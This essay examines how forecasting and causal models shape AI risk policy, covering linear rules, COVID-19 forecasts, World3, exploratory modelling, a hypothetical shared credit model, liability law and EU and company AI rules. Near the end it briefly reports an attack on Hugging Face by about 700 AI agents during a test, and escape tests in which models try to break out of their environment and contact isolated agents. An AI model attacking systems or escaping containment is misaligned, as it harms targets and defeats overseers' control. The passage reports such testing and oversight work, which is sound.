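In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared human judgement with simple linear rules. Such a rule multiplies each measure by a fixed weight and adds the results, so "linear" here means proportional. For example, Dawes predicted how well graduate students would do by combining their test scores, their grades and the selectivity of their college. The table shows the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is perfect.

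| What the judges predicted | Judges | Rule with equal weights | Rule with weights fitted to other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

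The equal-weight rule beat the judges in all four rows, and in three of them it also beat weights fitted to data. Fitted weights are unreliable in small samples. Dawes reports that it may take 15 or 20 cases per variable before fitted weights do better than equal weights.

A linear rule can work even if the true relation isn't proportional. In another experiment, people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, shape and shade, and the researchers had calculated the true values by multiplying these properties in pairs. People's estimates correlated 0.84 with the true values, and an equal-weight sum of the properties correlated 0.97. How well a linear rule works depends on whether more of each property always raises the outcome, whatever the values of the others. The number of links in a network doesn't meet this condition, because in the earlier model of cascades, networks with very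 few or very many links were safe and those in between were not.

The correlations also measure how well a rule orders cases rather than how accurately it predicts the size of an outcome. Suppose a harm doubles every year, with values of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in the first five years. A straight line fitted to these values predicts about 31 for the tenth year, but the true figure is 512. The line ranks the years correctly but underestimates the tenth by a factor of about 16.

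Dawes also defended using linear rules to predict long-range outcomes that nobody can yet measure. He argued that both people and rules predict the distant future less accurately, and that there was no evidence that rules lose more accuracy than people. His argument supports using a simple scoring rule to decide, for example, which AI products to inspect first. It supports forecasting the total harm from AI this way much more weakly, because all the studies in the table had many measured outcomes.

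### Forecasting COVID-19

Epidemics offer a better test of models with feedback. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from dozens of teams every week. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray et al., 2022) scored 28 models over 79 weeks on their forecasts of deaths one to four weeks ahead, and compared each model with a baseline that predicted as many deaths as in the most recent week.

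Mechanistic models simulate how people infect one another, while statistical models extend patterns in the data. The Hub also combined all the eligible forecasts into a single ensemble forecast. The table shows a selection. A lower error is better, and a 95 per cent range should contain 95 per cent of outcomes.

| Model | Type | Error relative to baseline | Outcomes inside the 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
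| COVIDhub-ensemble | Ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | Mechanistic | 0.63 | 93% |
| GT-DeepCOVID | Statistical | 0.75 | 84% |
| BPagano-RtDriven | Mechanistic | 0.77 | 72% |
| CMU-TimeSeries | Statistical | 0.78 | 77% |
| Baseline | No change | 1.00 | 88% |
| RobertWalraven-ESG | Statistical | 1.13 | 51% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | Mechanistic | 1.37 | 31% |

Both types appear near the top and the bottom, so including the feedback loop did not guarantee a good forecast. The ensemble was the most accurate overall because the models' errors partly cancelled out, but errors with a common cause do not cancel. Many teams assumed that restrictions on daily life would not change, so a sudden change could make all their forecasts wrong at once. Averaging forecasts of AI progress has the same weakness if the forecasters all extend the same trend.

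The models were least accurate when people most needed them. They tended to predict too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. Errors were about 76 per cent larger at four weeks than at one week. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, errors at 20 weeks were roughly three to four times as large as at one week.

COVID-19 cases were harder to forecast than deaths, which usually rise after cases do. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports on about 9.7 million case forecasts. During the growth phases of three large waves, fewer than half of outcomes fell inside the forecasts' 95 per cent ranges. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found that, three or four weeks ahead, even an ensemble forecast of cases was no more accurate than assuming no change.

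In *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024) found that about two-thirds of models predicted cases less accurately than a no-change forecast, and that no type of model, including ensembles, was best in general. The models did worse than in Cramer's results partly because Chharia and colleagues tested forecasts of cases rather than deaths, and forecasts four weeks ahead. They also measured error as a percentage of the true number. A forecast of zero is then only 100 per cent wrong, but a forecast ten times too high is 900 per cent wrong, so a few large overestimates can greatly increase a model's average error.

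The COVID-19 teams had frequent new data and learned within weeks whether they had been right. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither advantage and look years ahead, so their ranges should be much wider. The Hub's scores do not show how well a mechanistic model serves its main purpose, which is to estimate the effects of interventions. A team could forecast next month's deaths well without knowing how closing schools would affect them.

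### World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

The best-known long-range test of a feedback model concerns the world economy. Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, published a simulation of population, capital, resources and pollution in *World Dynamics* (1971). A team led by Dennis Meadows expanded it into World3, the model used in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). In World3's standard run, growth continues into the twenty-first century, and then industrial output, food and population decline as resources run short.

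The economist William Nordhaus attacked the method in a 1973 paper subtitled "Measurements without data". In a passage quoted in MacroBusiness' *Dr Keen* (2020), he complained that Forrester had predicted a peak in living standards in 1990 "without the scantest reference to economic theory or empirical data". That forecast failed, since average income worldwide has risen by more than half since 1990. Ugo Bardi notes in a 2011 book on the debate that Nordhaus's direct target was Forrester's model, although his criticism extended to World3. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, Allen (1975) also concluded that Forrester and Meadows overstated how suitable their model was.

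Nordhaus argued that Forrester's assumptions about population conflicted with evidence on income and population growth. Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had misused the evidence. They said each relation in the model described the effect of one variable while the others stayed fixed, whereas several variables had changed together in the data. This objection is fair, but it also means that Forrester could not easily have estimated those relations from the data himself.

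In a 2021 paper, Gaya Herrington compared four World3 scenarios with data from recent decades. Two fitted best. One assumes more resources than the standard run and ends in collapse, while the other assumes rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline. Like the growth curves, these two scenarios diverge mainly after the period she studied, so the data could not clearly separate them.

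In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's settings to fit newer data. Their version still showed growth followed by collapse, with most of the peaks slightly higher and a few years later. Because they chose the settings to match the data, the good fit did not test the original forecast, and most of the predicted decline was still in the future. A stronger test would compare World3 with a simple extension of pre-1972 trends, which might also have fitted the years of growth.

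The same difficulty will apply to models in which AI gradually weakens society. Many of them could fit data collected while institutions still work, but that fit would be poor evidence that a collapse will follow.

### Judgement without a model

People who extrapolate without formal models also make predictable mistakes, so this record doesn't show that decision-makers would be safer without models. In a 1975 study, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people numbers that grew exponentially, such as a pollution index, and asked them to continue the series. Often two-thirds of the participants gave answers below 10 per cent of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help.

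People also misjudge how quantities accumulate. In 2009 Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and John Sterman reported experiments in which participants saw a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute. Nearly all could say when the most people entered, but fewer than half could say when the store was fullest. The store is fullest when the number leaving overtakes the number entering, which can be long after entries peak. Someone making the same mistake would expect a shrinking profession to recover as soon as recruitment rises, even if more people were still leaving than joining.

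The correct answers in the 1975 study assumed that exponential growth would continue, but real growth eventually slows, so these experiments do not show that people always underestimate growth from AI. A formal model can have the same bias, as the premature S-curves did, but its arithmetic is correct and its assumptions are explicit, so other people can check them.

### Exploratory modelling

If an analyst cannot tell from the data which model is correct, they can run many plausible ones and look for a decision that turns out reasonably well in most of them. Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation called this approach exploratory modelling in 1993.

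Suppose a government is considering safeguards against AI-assisted fraud. Three models fit the data so far, but they predict that yearly losses will level off at $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion respectively. A basic safeguard costs $5 million a year and prevents half of the losses, while a strict one costs $50 million a year and prevents 90 per cent. The table shows each option's yearly cost, including the remaining losses, in millions of dollars.

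| Losses without a safeguard | No safeguard | Basic safeguard | Strict safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 51 |
| 100 | 100 | 55 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 505 | 150 |

The strict safeguard never costs more than $41 million above the best option in its row, while the basic one can cost $355 million more than the best. The government can therefore make a sensible choice without knowing which model is right. Even if the mildest model is the only alternative to the most severe one, the strict safeguard is cheaper on average than the basic one when the severe model has more than about a 10 per cent chance of being correct. The government then only has to judge whether the probability exceeds that threshold, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

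The answer depends on which models the analyst includes. Suppose a fourth model also predicts losses of $1 billion, but the strict safeguard drives users to unmonitored products and prevents no fraud. The strict safeguard then costs $1,050 million, which is $545 million more than the basic safeguard. Adding this model gives the basic safeguard the smaller worst-case excess, which reverses the recommendation.

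Counting models does not solve this problem. An option that succeeds in 900 of 1,000 models does not necessarily have a 90 per cent chance of success. An analyst who added 9,000 slight variations on a model in which it fails would lower the share to 9 per cent without learning anything new. Analysts can discard models that contradict known data, but early data often rule out very few.

EleutherAI took a step towards exploratory modelling by running its simulation of AI labour with values drawn from wide ranges. A fuller analysis would also vary the equations, for example by removing a feedback loop or adding a limit to growth. It could show which uncertainties change the decision and are therefore worth an experiment, but it could not account for a mechanism that every model leaves out.

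## How the choice of model changes the remedy

A government that compares safeguards under several models, as in the fraud example, can choose only among safeguards that somebody has thought of. Different causal models lead people to think of different safeguards. Courts and regulators also rely on causal models, often without stating them, and those models affect who pays for a harm and what companies must do to prevent it.

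### One credit model, ten lenders

In an imaginary city, ten lenders buy the same AI credit model from one vendor. Each year 10,000 small businesses apply for a loan. The model rejects 1,600 of the 2,000 that would default and 400 of the 8,000 that would repay. A repaid loan earns the lender $1,000 and a default costs $5,000, so lending to a group is profitable if more than 83 per cent of its businesses repay. The numbers are also invented, but researchers have studied several parts of the case.

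An analyst who uses a chain model follows an application from the data to the score, then to the refusal and the damage to the business. The obvious remedy is an error audit, in which people re-examine refused applications. The US Federal Trade Commission reported in 2012 that about 5 per cent of consumers had errors in a credit report that could make them pay more for products such as car loans.

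Checking all 2,000 refusals at $100 each would cost $200,000 a year. If reviewers found 100 of the 400 wrongful refusals, each correction would cost $2,000, twice what the lender earns from the loan, so lenders probably wouldn't run these checks voluntarily. The checks would also miss businesses whose files are accurate but contain too little information. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found in 2021 that credit scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income Americans, largely because their files contain less information.

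Suppose 300 of the refused businesses are market stalls that deal in cash, and 270 of them would repay. The vendor retrains the model every year on the loans that lenders made. Because the stalls never get loans, the new data contain no evidence of the mistake, and the next model repeats it. An analyst looking for feedback would therefore suggest approving some refused applicants at random. Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman reported an experiment of this kind in 2010. A South African lender lent to a random selection of applicants it would narrowly have rejected, and the loans were profitable.

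In the imaginary city, approving 5 per cent of refused applicants would mean 100 loans. About 80 would default, for a net loss of $380,000. Only about 15 would go to market stalls. If 14 of those were repaid, the true repayment rate for stalls could be anywhere from 68 to nearly 100 per cent, so the lenders wouldn't know whether it was above the 83 per cent needed to break even. If all 100 loans went to stalls, about 90 would be repaid and the lenders would earn $40,000, but they would first have to suspect a problem with stalls. Neither experiment would produce data on people who never apply because they expect a refusal.

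Refusals may do more damage when they are concentrated in one place. Suppose a district has 50 shops, a shop closes if it can't get credit, and the district's only wholesaler leaves if it has fewer than 35 customers. The wholesaler stays after 15 closures but leaves after the 16th, and the remaining 34 shops then close too. An analyst who expects a threshold would suggest limiting how much credit lenders can jointly withdraw from a district in a year. Each extra loan would lose about $4,500 on average if it went to a typical refused business, but earn $400 if it went to a market stall.

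This limit would not help wrongly refused businesses scattered across the city, and regulators would have to guess the threshold. Hoai-Luu Nguyen found in 2019 that when an American bank branch closed, new lending to nearby small businesses fell by about 10 per cent and stayed lower for up to six years. This shows that local credit can be slow to recover, but not that districts have a tipping point.

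An analyst who uses a cascade model would look at what connects the lenders and find that all ten make the same mistakes. Strictly speaking, the vendor's error is a common cause, but a cascade would follow if refused businesses could not pay their own suppliers, who then defaulted too. If the lenders had independent models with the same error rates, three lenders in a row would refuse a sound business only 1 time in 8,000. With the shared model, a business that one lender refuses is refused by the others too, so 400 sound businesses go without credit instead of about one. The remedy is for lenders to use models from different vendors, though this would probably help less than these figures suggest because different companies' models make correlated errors.

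Variety is expensive for the lenders because it also gives more chances to businesses that would default. The shared model stops 80 per cent of them, but three independent models would all refuse only 51 per cent. Bad loans would rise from 400 to 976, and the lenders would earn about $2.5 million a year less than with the shared model. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021, using a mathematical model of hiring, that firms sharing an algorithm can make worse decisions overall even if it is the most accurate one available to each firm. In this example, however, sharing benefits the lenders and harms the businesses they refuse.

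| Model | Problem | Remedy | Yearly cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Wrongful refusals | Error audits | $200,000 for reviewers | Accurate files with too little information |
| Feedback | No repayment data on refused businesses | Random approvals | $380,000 in net losses | People who never apply |
| Threshold | A district loses too much credit | Limit on local withdrawal | About $4,500 for each typical extra loan | Refusals scattered across the city |
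| Cascade | One vendor's error in every lender | Varied suppliers | Up to $2.5 million in lost profit | Errors in data that all suppliers use |

The remedies also interfere with one another. A single vendor can pool the results of random approvals from all ten lenders, whereas ten vendors would each have a tenth of the data unless they shared it. But a lender with a different model might lend to market stalls and discover that they repay. Random approvals are probably the best place to start, because they show how often refusals are wrong, which a regulator needs to know to judge the other three remedies.

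### Causation in law

A claimant who sues for negligence usually has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The carelessness must also be a "proximate cause", meaning a cause connected closely enough to the harm to make the defendant responsible. It need not be the last cause before the harm.

Courts often decide whether a cause is proximate by asking if the defendant could have foreseen harm of that kind. In the *Wagon Mound* case of 1961, oil that had leaked from a ship into Sydney Harbour caught fire during welding work and burned a wharf. The Privy Council in London held that the ship's operator was not liable for the fire, because it could not reasonably have foreseen that the oil would burn on water.

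The but-for test works well for a single chain of causes but badly when several causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. If ten lenders all refuse a loan to a market stall, each can point out that the other nine would have refused it anyway. The vendor of the model they all used can't make this argument, because its model produced all ten refusals. A claim would still face other obstacles, since courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by carelessness. When two fires merge and either would have destroyed a house, many American courts drop the but-for test and ask whether each fire was a "substantial factor" in the loss.

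Thresholds produce odder results. If lenders refuse exactly 16 shops in the district, the number at which the wholesaler leaves, each refusal is a but-for cause of its leaving. If they refuse 20, none is, because 19 would have been enough. Each lender therefore seems to have a stronger defence in the second case, even though the lenders together did more damage.

One alternative is to divide liability among the contributors. The drug DES caused cancer in some daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. The daughters could not show which company had made their mothers' pills, so in 1980 the Supreme Court of California allowed them to claim from manufacturers according to market share. In 2025 a German court accepted that large emitters of greenhouse gases could in principle be liable in proportion to their emissions. It still rejected a Peruvian farmer's claim against the energy company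 RWE, because the flood risk to his house was too low.

Market-share liability assumes that harm is proportional to each company's share of the market. If several companies sold an identical drug, one with 30 per cent of sales probably caused about 30 per cent of the injuries. But suppose one lender made four of the 16 refusals in the district. Under market-share liability, it would pay for a quarter of the damage, even though 38 of the 50 shops would have survived without its refusals.

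Under strict liability, which courts have long applied to activities such as blasting, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness but must still prove causation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, makes causation easier to prove in claims about software. Courts must presume a causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a business that was refused a loan.

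One good reason to keep the requirement of proximate cause is that it limits liability. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a lender that had relied on an audit but was not the accountants' client could not recover from them for mere negligence. Otherwise a single mistake could have exposed the accountants to claims of any size from any number of people. An AI vendor whose scores reach thousands of businesses is in a similar position.

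Proximate cause also helps people know what to avoid. A lender can check that it has matched debts to the right business, but it can't know that its refusal will be the sixteenth in a district. If it had to pay for the other 34 shops, it might stop lending in fragile districts altogether, which would bring those districts closer to the threshold. But what counts as foreseeable can change. Once researchers have shown that a feedback loop exists, a company that ignores it will find it harder to argue that nobody could have known.

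### Causal assumptions in AI rules

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects on health, safety, rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", from the developer to the companies that build products on its model.

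The definition describes a chain with many branches, in which a defect travels downstream and need not feed back. Kolt and colleagues criticise it for largely ignoring that risk in connected systems is unpredictable and cascades. They have a point, because "reasonably foreseeable" resembles the test in *Wagon Mound*, and harm from an unexpected combination of loops might not meet it. But they quote only part of the definition. A risk can also qualify because of a model's reach, and the phrase about the value chain covers one way a risk can spread widely.

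The definition does not cover the shared credit model, because that model is not general-purpose. The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, including assessing individuals' creditworthiness, but they mostly deal with one system at a time.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold is a trigger that lawmakers chose, not a tipping point. One of the Act's recitals says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk (reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit). CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, questions whether training computation is a sufficient or even necessary measure of risk.

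A fixed threshold can cover too few models or too many. If software efficiency triples every year, then after two years developers can match a model at the threshold with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ calculations, and the new model falls outside the presumption. Growing budgets also bring ordinary models above the threshold. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice assumed that the duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

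The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026.

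Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to model each systemic risk and estimate its probability and severity. The chapter defines risk modelling as a structured process for "specifying pathways" to harm, which most naturally suggests a chain, but it allows any method that is at least state of the art. The features that companies should consider include whether a risk can cascade, whether it is hard to reverse, and whether a few events could do disproportionate damage. A company can therefore include loops and thresholds in its model, but it could probably also comply by modelling a set of chains.

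Incident reporting follows the linear model more closely, because after a serious incident a company must send the EU's AI Office the chain of events and a root cause analysis. The company has two days to file a first report if its AI model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days if someone died. A company that investigates its own model may not notice that a competitor's model failed in the same way on the same day. The AI Office will receive reports from both, so it could look for common causes that neither company can see.

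Before going ahead with a model, the company must decide whether the risk is acceptable, using tiers defined mainly by capability. It must add a safety margin, partly because the model may improve after the assessment. The size of the margin depends on how long safeguards take to build. If a dangerous capability doubles every four months and the safeguards take six months to build, the company must start building them when the capability reaches about 35 per cent of the dangerous level.

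### Company capability thresholds

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, also uses capability thresholds as triggers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra became the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This level triggers stronger safeguards.

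A threshold like this is based on a causal chain that starts with what one model can do. Capability is easier to measure than harm, and a company can act on it before any damage occurs. But the threshold does not depend on how many copies of the model are running, whether they communicate, or how many institutions rely on them. In the attack on Hugging Face, about 700 agents took part during a test, before any public release. A rule based on one agent's ability and applied only at release would have missed the agents' combined ability and taken effect after the attack. Anthropic's warning threshold for automated research is closer to a feedback model, because it concerns how much AI is speeding up AI development.

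OpenAI has since changed its approach. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring would take about 20 per cent extra computing power. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that by November a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to escape from their test environment and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from, which tests the connections between agents as well as the agents' abilities. The company acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

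Touzet and colleagues propose basing decisions on estimated harm instead of capability alone. Developers would model complete scenarios, independent experts would audit these risk models, and regulators would compare the results with a limit set in advance. But the estimates are very uncertain. In the ransomware study, estimates from human and simulated experts sometimes differed more than tenfold, so an AI model could pass or fail depending on which experts the developer asked.

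Touzet and colleagues also found that all five industries they surveyed, including nuclear power and aviation, combine such estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They argue that AI needs both, but developers can't yet give strong guarantees about models whose inner workings they don't understand.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators who wait for complete evidence may get it too late to be useful. They propose that regulators be able to act early and on a large scale, with automated oversight where human checks can't keep up. They also propose changing rules as new information arrives, and accepting a lower standard of evidence when a risk could spread through connected systems. For instance, regulators might tighten a safety standard after interim results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses,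 instead of waiting for the final report.

The last proposal is a version of the precautionary principle, which supports action before anyone has conclusively established a risk. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* explains that precaution already influences EU rules, alongside the principle that controls should be proportionate. Critics object that precaution fails a cost-benefit test because it gives up too many of the benefits of new technology.

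Kolt and colleagues reply that when a harm spreads, delay often multiplies the damage, while the cost of acting early grows only linearly. Suppose a harm costs $1 million in its first month and doubles every month, and a safeguard costs $1 million a month and prevents all of it. If the regulator waits six months to find out whether the harm is real, it risks $63 million of damage to save $6 million on the safeguard. Acting at once is worthwhile if the harm has more than about a 10 per cent chance of being real.

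That result depends on the assumed growth. If the harm levels off at $2 million a month, six months of delay risks only $11 million, and the chance must be above 55 per cent for acting at once to make sense. Regulators often can't tell the two curves apart from early data. A regulator who acts early because a harm is spreading exponentially therefore relies on the part of the model that is hardest to test. Successful early action also prevents the harm that would have shown whether the model was right.

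Sometimes the harm that early action is meant to prevent never comes. Kolt and colleagues use pandemic lockdowns as an example of measures that work best early. But in 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that did not happen. Researchers linked the vaccine to about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The harm from acting early on AI can also grow over time. For example, a ban on a useful credit model would deny loans to new businesses that might have expanded and hired people.

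Rules that adapt can limit these burdens, because a regulator can drop a measure that proves unnecessary. Kolt and colleagues point out that the main AI governance frameworks have ways to change but do not specify what information should lead to a change. They see advantages in this flexibility, since detailed rules can't anticipate everything. But it is risky for measures based on weak evidence, because if nobody has said in advance what would count as a false alarm, supporters can always argue that the harm is still to come.

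How fast a capability grows also affects how often the rules need review. The drafting chairs suggested reviewing the Code about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases, but a capability that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years.

The objection is weakest against early measures that are cheap, easy to reverse and informative. Exploratory modelling can help a regulator choose among them. In the credit example, the regulator could order random approvals for one year and announce beforehand what repayment rate among refused businesses would justify a stronger remedy. If most of the refusals proved correct, the order would expire and the city would have spent about $380,000.
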